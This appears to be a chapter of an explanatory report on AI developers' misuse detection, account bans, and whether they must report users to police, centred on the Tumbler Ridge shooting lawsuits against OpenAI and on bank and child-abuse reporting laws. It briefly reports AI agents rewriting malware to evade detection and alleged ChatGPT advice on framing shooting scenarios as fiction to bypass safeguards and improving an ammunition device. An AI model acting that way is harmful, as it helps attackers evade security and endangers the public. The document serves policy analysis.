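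Appeals give only a partial view of how often Anthropic bans accounts wrongly. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of the appeals succeeded. The overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed. If 11% of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but Anthropic has not published enough information to determine it.

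Figures for particular kinds of misuse are much smaller. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, and describes them as "just a subset" of its bans in that period. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two-thirds used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. That proportion may not hold for attackers in general, since someone who writes malware probably leaves more for an investigator to study than someone who asks a few questions about a network.

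OpenAI usually counts operations rather than accounts. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing such cases, and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company banned two "clusters" of accounts, which probably originated in China, but doesn't give the size of either. Operators in one cluster posed as Americans and complained online that data centers were raising electricity bills. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response.

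In September 2026, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign targeting the company, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). The campaign was apparently meant for distillation, the use of one model's answers or reasoning to train or improve another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The published count shows that a company can count linked accounts when it wants to, but it is little help in estimating how much misuse harms the public, because distillation mainly hurts the developer whose model is copied.

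### What the case studies add

The case studies are more informative than the totals about what people do with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men through a fake dating agency. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produce daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. Some workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

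OpenAI thinks this operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. But its main evidence is what the scammers typed, and it could not verify their claims about their earnings, though a bank or a police force could have.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator, whose methods and targets fit state espionage, used Claude to automate much of a campaign against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. If a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

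Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but disruption often came after the damage. The Russian-speaking operator copied mail from at least eight organizations and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. At a software firm, the same criminals went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The developer's speed advantage helps little if the developer takes weeks to notice the account.

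OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster, without gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. Anthropic has said more recently that AI has closed much of the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. These accounts differ somewhat but are compatible, since old methods pose a new problem when one person can use them to do the work of a team. If Anthropic is right, developers can no longer assume that a sophisticated operation belongs to a government, and a single account deserves more attention than it used to.

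Google can see both how attackers use its AI model and what they do to their victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Google's model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. In May 2026, Google reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding it first.

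Developers and other companies have to share what they know to link an attacker's use of AI to its effects on victims. Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft had described the technique a Russian-speaking operator used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel WiFi. The operator was also attacking Microsoft's cloud email service, so Microsoft was well placed to see what happened to victims, while Anthropic could see the operator's instructions.

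### What the companies leave out

Anthropic warns that the cases in its reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. An ordinary invoice fraud like Ray's would probably not appear among them. Readers who judged misuse by these reports would expect far more spies and far fewer petty fraudsters than a developer's reviewers presumably see.

The companies also give little idea of how many cases reach governments. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

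The most useful missing figures would replace the invented numbers in the worked example. Neither OpenAI's account of its process nor Anthropic's enforcement figures include how many conversations the company's systems flag or how many of those flags its reviewers dismiss. It is harder to estimate how much misuse the systems miss, because no one has noticed it. But a company could plant test cases, or have people review a random sample of conversations that the classifiers did not flag, and publish the results.

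Without such figures, a report of little or no misuse is hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no malicious hacking on its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and credited the Mythos safeguards with greatly reducing that model's ability to do harm in this area. The company may well be right, but a count of detected misuse also falls when detection gets worse. Two months later, Anthropic judged its misuse classifiers too weak for the models it was about to release.

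### Where the developer's sight ends

A developer sees the most about its users when they use its own chatbot. Many requests come through an application programming interface (API), which lets a deployer's software send requests to the model. The developer may then know the deployer but not the person typing. If one of the deployer's customers is a fraudster, banning the deployer also cuts off all the honest customers, so the developer depends on the deployer to identify the fraudster. Some of the developer's checks may not cover a deployer's customers. For example, Anthropic's description of its screening for child sexual abuse images covers only its own services.

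A thief can also use a deployer's connection. Anthropic describes attackers who stole API keys, the passwords for such connections, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Those requests appeared to the developer to come from a legitimate customer. Criminals now resell stolen keys on a black market, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. The key's owner may be the first to notice the theft, from charges on the bill.

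Users can also go elsewhere when a model refuses, so a refusal may not prevent the harm. OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement after its user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back.

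The same reports described an effort that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that also ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. When people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer has no accounts to ban and no logs to read. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests before releasing it, but can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

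Monitoring is still useful because many people who could avoid it don't bother. The two influence operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used ChatGPT, even though Chinese open-weight models were available and OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI said it could not determine why. The operators may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient. But the people most worth catching are also the most likely to avoid monitored services, so the misuse that developers find probably understates how much careful groups do.

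A developer can also design its system so that it cannot read users' conversations. In May 2026, Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode in which its AI processes chats that Meta itself cannot read. This protects the many innocent people whose conversations a reviewer might otherwise open. The model can still refuse a request, since it has to process the words to answer them, and in principle a classifier could run inside the same private system. But no reviewer could check whether a flag was right. With a thousand false flags for every person planning harm, the system could safely do little more than decline to answer. The company would also have no conversation to give the police, even if they brought a warrant.

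A company that cannot read its users' messages would still have some evidence of misuse. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, yet it supplied the tip that led OpenAI to the Cambodian scammers. It presumably relied on complaints from victims and on how the accounts behaved. Those signs are more useful for detecting a scam that contacts thousands of strangers than a person planning an attack alone, who may give nobody a reason to complain before the attack.

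## When a developer tells the police about a user

A developer can't undo a police visit the way it can restore a wrongly banned account, and for most kinds of misuse no law specifies when it should call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

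### The Tumbler Ridge case

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to consider whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for referral then required.

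OpenAI staff debated alerting the police after the user described scenarios involving gun violence, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). But such material rarely meets a test that requires both credibility and imminence, because someone can write about shootings for weeks without mentioning a place or a date.

The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT either. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users missed. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public, and then reported it to the police.

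On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks later and complained afterwards that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". O'Leary's letter followed within two days. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

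OpenAI still tests for an imminent and credible risk, in nearly the same words as before, but it has changed what evidence it will accept. The published wording is therefore a poor guide to how the company behaves, because two reviewers could apply the same phrase to the same conversation and reach opposite decisions.

O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the attack. A company that lowers its threshold can recheck the accounts it banned under the old one. This would be much less work than reading new flags, since reviewers have already identified those accounts. The letter includes promises to improve detection of repeat offenders and regularly reassess the automated thresholds, but no promise to recheck accounts that were already banned.

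It is also easy to write criteria that catch a case whose outcome is already known. The harder test is how many other people the new criteria catch, and how many of them would have hurt anyone. OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 isn't enough to tell.

### What US law allowed OpenAI to do

The Stored Communications Act, the federal statute behind the warrant rule that protected Ray's conversations, also limits what a provider may hand over voluntarily. A company that carries or stores messages for the public generally may not disclose their contents. One exception lets a provider give messages to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

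The word "may" means that the statute permits a provider to disclose in good faith but does not require it to. A separate federal law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI's old threshold followed this exception quite closely, since "without delay" and "imminent" mean much the same thing here. A company that refers users on weaker signs must still believe there is an emergency, which would be hard to claim about a person who might do something violent within the next year. The statute also defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which leaves some doubt about whether the exception covers a call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A cautious company could ask the FBI to pass the information on.

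The statute may not apply to chatbots. Congress passed it in 1986 with messages between people in mind, whereas a chatbot user writes to the company's own software. OpenAI cited the statute as a reason to keep the attacker's conversations sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases in San Francisco, ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny reports that she also found OpenAI had not shown that it couldn't itself consent to disclosure.

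That ruling concerned sealing court papers, and another judge may see the question differently. If the statute does not apply, developers are freer to call the police about a user, and users lose the statute's warrant protection. Whether or not it applies, the statute does not oblige a developer to call, so the plaintiffs have to find a duty elsewhere.

### What the lawsuits claim

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March 2026, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack (Fortune, 2026). In April, victims' families filed seven suits in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters (The New York Times, 2026). On September 2, people who were at the school, including students, filed thirty more (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).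 British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

The province itself sued on September 21. It mainly alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the filing: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province also alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and claimed to protect minors and the public, while its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". No court has yet tested these allegations.

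One family's complaint alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o, then one of its main models, to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", according to Michigan Public (2026). *Mother Jones* has since reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT suggested presenting shooting scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards, and that it praised an ammunition device the attacker had 3D-printed and advised on improving it.

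The plaintiffs have a good reason to claim both that OpenAI failed to call the police and that ChatGPT helped the attacker. To win in negligence, they must show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this caused the harm. American courts are reluctant to find a duty to stop somebody else's crime, so a case based only on the failure to call the police could fail at the first step. The claim that ChatGPT helped the attacker avoids much of that difficulty because it concerns OpenAI's own product. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Lee calls the province's theory new and the obstacles real.

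### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In motions filed in September, it said the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and that many witnesses and records are there. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report. If OpenAI wins this point, a Canadian court will probably decide what it owed the victims, and American precedents could guide that court but not bind it.

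OpenAI's defense on the merits became public on December 7, 2026, weeks after it filed the motion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

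These numbers help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, although they don't include how many violent requests it answered. They help less on the question of what the company knew, because 1,800 refusals were a lot of warning about one person if OpenAI was tracking them. Employees don't necessarily see the requests a model refuses, but a developer could easily have its systems alert a reviewer after the hundredth refusal.

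OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent material easier to get. It says that after a run of cautious answers, the attacker complained about the new versions and announced a move to another company's AI, and that the attacker's use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, OpenAI's safeguards worked as intended, but OpenAI could then see much less of what a dangerous user was doing. The attacker's new AI company, if there was one, would not have known about the June ban.

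Altman had meanwhile written to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The motion to dismiss depends on the distinction between regretting a decision and having had a legal duty to decide otherwise.

OpenAI makes a similar defense in the suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. A widow also alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In its answer to one of the suits, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

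OpenAI can't so easily deny knowledge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had looked at the account and argued about whether to call the police. In the Florida litigation, the widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A free-speech defense fits claims about what ChatGPT wrote much better than claims that OpenAI should have called the police.

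### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

The therapist's duty that OpenAI disclaims comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) reviews the case and asks whether courts should extend the duty to AI companies.

In 1969 a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians told the campus police, orally and in writing, that he needed to be confined. The police questioned him, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family, and her parents sued.

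The court held that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone identifiable, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Confidentiality does not remove this duty because, in the court's words, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Lior counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, and 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat, much as the federal emergency rule permits providers to. Four states do neither.

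How closely OpenAI resembles a therapist depends partly on its relationship with the user. People normally have no legal duty to control another person's behavior, but *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists because they take on a patient's care. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users whom nobody at the company has met. If having an account were enough to create a special relationship, the exception would cover nearly all of them.

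OpenAI was more involved than a bystander, though. It set the rules, watched for breaches, could end the user's access, and assigned people to assess this user in particular. Corley described a central issue in the cases as how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A court that wanted to find a special relationship could base it on OpenAI's human review of the user, which would limit the duty to the few users whose cases a company's staff have assessed.

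The requirement of an identifiable victim is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Tarasoff's killer had one woman in mind, and the therapist could have worked out who she was. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the June review suggests that the attacker had named anyone. In 1980 the same California court considered a case in which a county released a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighborhood, and he then killed one. The court found that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened a particular child. It also rejected the parents' argument that the county should at least have told the local police.

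Lior notes that courts in other states have been more flexible, and that some ask only whether the harm was foreseeable. There is a sensible argument for their approach in a case like this one. A therapist who doesn't know the victim's name has nobody to warn, but a company can report a user to the police without knowing whom the user might attack, because officers need only the user's name and address to visit the user.

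Lior doubts that even trained psychotherapists can reliably predict violence, and the *Tarasoff* court heard the same objection. It answered that a therapist doesn't have to be right every time, only to use the skill that the profession ordinarily expects. That standard works for a profession with training, licensing and colleagues who can testify about what they would have done. People who review chat logs have no comparable standard, and they read the words of a stranger they can't question. When real planners are very rare, most of the flags they review are also false.

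The prediction problem matters less if the province's main allegation is true and managers overruled trained staff who judged the user dangerous enough to report. OpenAI would then have more to explain if this was the only such request it refused than if it had refused five hundred and been wrong about one. The public doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

*Tarasoff* also complicates the province's case on causation. The clinicians called the police, who talked to the patient and let him go, and he later killed Tarasoff. If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, eight months before the attack, officers might have found guns, earlier threats or a worried relative, none of which OpenAI could see. They might equally have spoken to the user briefly and left.

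### Whether a duty would make people safer

Lior favors a narrow duty that would start with conversations that automated systems have already flagged. The June 2025 account would be a relatively easy case because people had reviewed it too. She argues that such a duty may suit software companies better than therapists, since the law expects less confidentiality from the companies.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Users may have few legal rights over what they type, but many believe nobody will read it, and some tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor. If they learn that writing about violent thoughts can lead to a police report, some will stop doing so. They will then no longer receive advice to seek help, which ChatGPT gave the Tumbler Ridge attacker 500 times.

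The dissent in *Tarasoff* made this objection about therapy, and there is some evidence for it. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet or stayed away from therapy, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and chatbots differ from therapy in many ways, but it shows that we can't assume a duty to warn saves lives.

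A duty that begins when a company finds a threat also gives the company a reason not to look for one. Lior acknowledges this but expects courts to reject willful blindness as an excuse. They might, but willful blindness would be hard to prove against a company that had designed its service so that its staff could not read conversations and had advertised this as privacy.

### When the police visit the wrong person

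Most discussion of Tumbler Ridge concerns whether OpenAI should have called the police. Mistaken reports attract less attention, partly because the person reported may never find out why the police came. Officers arrive knowing little more than a few alarming sentences. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot a man dead at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing and hostages at his address. A developer acts in good faith and provides more evidence than a hoax caller, but its report can also send armed officers to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong.

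In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist warns that users could face "police investigations or worse" if the reporting standard is too low. Geist adds that a standard written for chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, because technology companies handle those too.

The lawsuits push companies toward more reports. Suppose a company expects to lose *L* if it stays silent about a user who then attacks, and *W* if it reports someone harmless. If a report always prevented the attack, the company would save money by reporting any user whose chance of attacking is greater than

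*W* / (*W* + *L*).

If a missed attack costs $100 million and a wrong report costs $100,000 (both figures are invented), the threshold for reporting is about 0.1%, so the company would report a person who is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Raising the cost of a wrong report to $1 million raises the threshold to about 1%.

That might still be the right policy. Saving eight lives is worth many unnecessary visits, if the visits are gentle and prevent attacks. But the company's costs don't measure how gentle the visits are or whether they prevent attacks. A wrongly reported user will rarely have the evidence or the money to sue, so *W* is probably far smaller for the company than for the people it reports. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits for staying silent about one user, and its lawyers have probably noticed that silence carries more legal risk than reporting.

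The state can make mistakes less damaging without changing the threshold. Police could send a mental health worker with an officer when a report contains no sign of a weapon or a planned date. They could also tell the developer what they found. Without that information, a company can't learn whether its reviewers report users too readily or not readily enough, however many experts it hires. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, but her letter describes only OpenAI sending information to the police and doesn't mention the police sending any back.

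### The proposals

After the shooting, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened regulation, saying he expected OpenAI to make changes or the government would step in. A federal online safety bill followed in June. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said it couldn't come soon enough, even though it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

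Eby had called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. In September, after *Mother Jones* published its first report on the conversations, Sharma went further and asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). She had to ask because criminal law in Canada is a federal responsibility.

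A new offense could punish a company whose chatbot helps somebody plan a killing, which would give developers a reason to improve their models' refusals. It could instead punish a company that fails to report what it finds. Unless Parliament defined that offense tightly, it would give developers a reason to report anyone who worried them, since the threat of prosecution raises *L* and leaves *W* unchanged.

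A proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, as summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*, would require chatbot providers to maintain, disclose and follow a policy for how they escalate signs of violence. Providers would report credible, specific and imminent threats to the authorities after human review. They would use their own discretion over material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The proposal would impose no general duty to monitor users, which avoids some of the constitutional problems with making companies search on the government's behalf.

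Geist would start by only requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and, every year, the total number of disclosures they make to governments and police. If the standards prove too strict, he thinks the government should work on uniform ones. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He points out that a minister had to summon executives just to find out what the process was.

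| | When the company must tell the police | What it must publish | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law now, for threats of violence | Never, though it may in an emergency | Nothing | The company |
| Lior's narrow duty | When flagged conversations show a serious danger and a warning is a reasonable response | Not addressed | Courts, case by case |
| New York University | When a threat is credible, specific and imminent | Its escalation policy | The proposed framework, with company discretion below it |
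| Geist | No new duty | Its standards and yearly totals | The company at first, then perhaps the government |

None of these proposals would clearly have led OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. The New York University test is, if anything, stricter than OpenAI's current one, because it requires a specific threat, while OpenAI no longer requires a target, a method or a time. The account would probably have fallen into the test's discretionary category, where OpenAI's managers could still have decided not to call. Under Geist's approach, OpenAI could have published its old threshold and followed it without calling the police. Lior's duty comes closest to requiring a call, but a court would have ruled on it only after the deaths.

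Disclosure would still have helped. If OpenAI had published its threshold in early 2025, police forces and psychologists could have objected that people who plan shootings don't always name a date. OpenAI seems to have learned this from its own advisers some time after the ban. Governments could also have decided whether they wanted more reports and whether their police could handle them.

To check whether a company followed its published policy in a particular case, someone has to read the conversation and the reviewers' notes. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat history, and OpenAI refused. By December the province had attached the complete logs to its complaint in San Francisco, but a judge had to order even part of that record opened to the public.

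## Laws that make companies report to the state

US law does not require AI developers to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting. But the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report a suspicious $5,000 payment, and section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find. Each law produces millions of reports a year, so the two are the best available guide to what would happen if Congress made AI developers report misuse.

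### How banks report their customers

Ray needs a bank account to collect the contractor's $40,000. The bank has to verify his identity before he can use the account, and it has to keep records of his transactions. If he deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, even if nothing looks wrong. If it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, it must generally file a suspicious activity report, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The bank is not allowed to tell Ray about that report.

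The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 464 agencies that can search its database directly. Those agencies and federal partners with their own connections ran more than 63.9 million searches that fiscal year.

Investigators can also ask thousands of institutions at once, through FinCEN, whether a suspect has an account with them. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information with one another about suspected money laundering. No law sets up a comparable exchange for AI developers.

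FinCEN also helps victims recover stolen money. In fiscal 2025, a program it runs with foreign counterparts received reports of $362.6 million in losses. The partners froze about half of that money and returned $95.5 million to victims. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, a category that includes false bank details like those in Ray's letter. The program works because victims complain quickly, while banks can still stop the payments. A developer that reported only a suspicious letter would often have no payment to identify.

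### How useful the bank reports are

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025. Nobody knows how many of them were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN can't tell institutions which kinds to send more of.

The most pessimistic figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. It says that only about 4% of the more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports that banks filed in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks have an interest in a low figure because they want to file fewer reports, and a report that nobody follows up may still become useful when a second bank reports the same customer. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that agencies using FinCEN's portal had opened about 5.4% of the cash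 reports filed from 2014 through 2023. That low figure is less surprising because a cash report doesn't require suspicion.

FinCEN's own figures look much better. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators opened had at least one bank report on the main subject. But with more than 20 million cash reports a year, many people who run restaurants or car lots have one too. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) cites that figure as evidence that the reports are losing value, although a report can also matter in a case that started another way. In FinCEN's survey of its users, 91% considered the data valuable, but only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what can be concluded from the results.

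Banks have good reason to report too much, because a bank that files a useless report risks far less than one that misses a money launderer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. A former tax investigator writing for the law firm Adams and Reese recalls that many reports reaching the field were based largely on cash activity. Regulators have noticed the problem, and the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, points to October 2025 guidance meant to let banks concentrate on what is most valuable to investigators.

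### How online services report child sexual abuse

Under section 2258A, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which must then make the report available to the police. The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and made providers keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days. It also raised the fines, so a provider with at least 100 million monthly users now faces up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones.

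The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) notes that the law does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan for" violations. Many companies search for them voluntarily.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, more than 99% of them from companies. Of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report, just over 300 did, and five filed over three-quarters of the total. The count therefore depends heavily on how hard a few companies look. It also depends on what the law requires companies to report. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes largely to the new duty to report it rather than to a sudden rise in the crime.

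These reports are more reliable than the bank reports because the material is itself illegal and software can match a known image almost perfectly. NCMEC says it referred to law enforcement more than 18.8 million reports that had enough information to act on, and classed more than 4.5 million as informational. Those numbers add up to more than the year's total, so NCMEC must have counted some reports twice, but they suggest that roughly four in five contained something police could use. They don't show whether police had time to use it. More than 10% of companies' reports didn't contain enough information to establish where the offense took place.

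### What AI companies report

OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. As with account bans, some of the increase may come from better detection. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic, though it has many more users.

Totals for the whole industry can be very misleading. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but most of the increase did not come from abuse by chatbot users. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after it scanned data collected for training its models and found copies of known abuse images, as Stanford CIS explains. None of those reports gave police anything to act on. Amazon said that the data came from third parties and that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack actionable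 details, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. MediaPost reports that other large companies that scanned their training data made only "a handful of reports" but said more about where the material came from.

The remaining reports do mostly concern users. More than 145,000 describe people using AI to alter or otherwise engage with an abuse file without a text prompt, and more than 30,000 describe people who uploaded a file and typed a request to generate new material. Another 133,000 mention AI without explaining how anyone used it. NCMEC also listed companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offense happened, including xAI, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and Amazon's AI division, though it says that Amazon and xAI improved early in 2026. Congress could prevent some of these omissions by specifying in a law on AI misuse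 what a report must contain.

### Why Congress did not order companies to search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which usually means that police need a warrant based on probable cause. If they search without one, a court will often exclude what they found from the trial. The amendment does not stop a private company from searching its own service and handing over what it finds, unless the company is acting as the government's agent.

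If Congress ordered every online service to scan every user's files, the services would probably be acting as government agents searching without warrants. In a prosecution for possessing abuse images, the images are the main evidence. Stanford CIS (2020), a research center at Stanford Law School, points out that a court that excluded the images would probably have to dismiss the case. Because mandatory scanning could let abusers go free, Congress required companies to report abuse images but left searching up to them.

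A law can make a company an agent of the government by strongly encouraging it to act, even without ordering it to. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol. The rules did not require the tests at issue, but they overrode conflicting state laws and labor agreements, entitled the regulator to some results and penalized workers who refused. The Court treated the tests as government searches but upheld them as reasonable because of the need for safe railroads.

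Defendants have made the same argument against section 2258A. In *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted of child sexual exploitation argued that Yahoo and Facebook had been government actors when they investigated his accounts. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld his conviction. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," it held, because the companies were free not to search. According to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, a federal appeals court in New York reached a similar conclusion about the messaging service Kik. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about Google in a case covered by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026).

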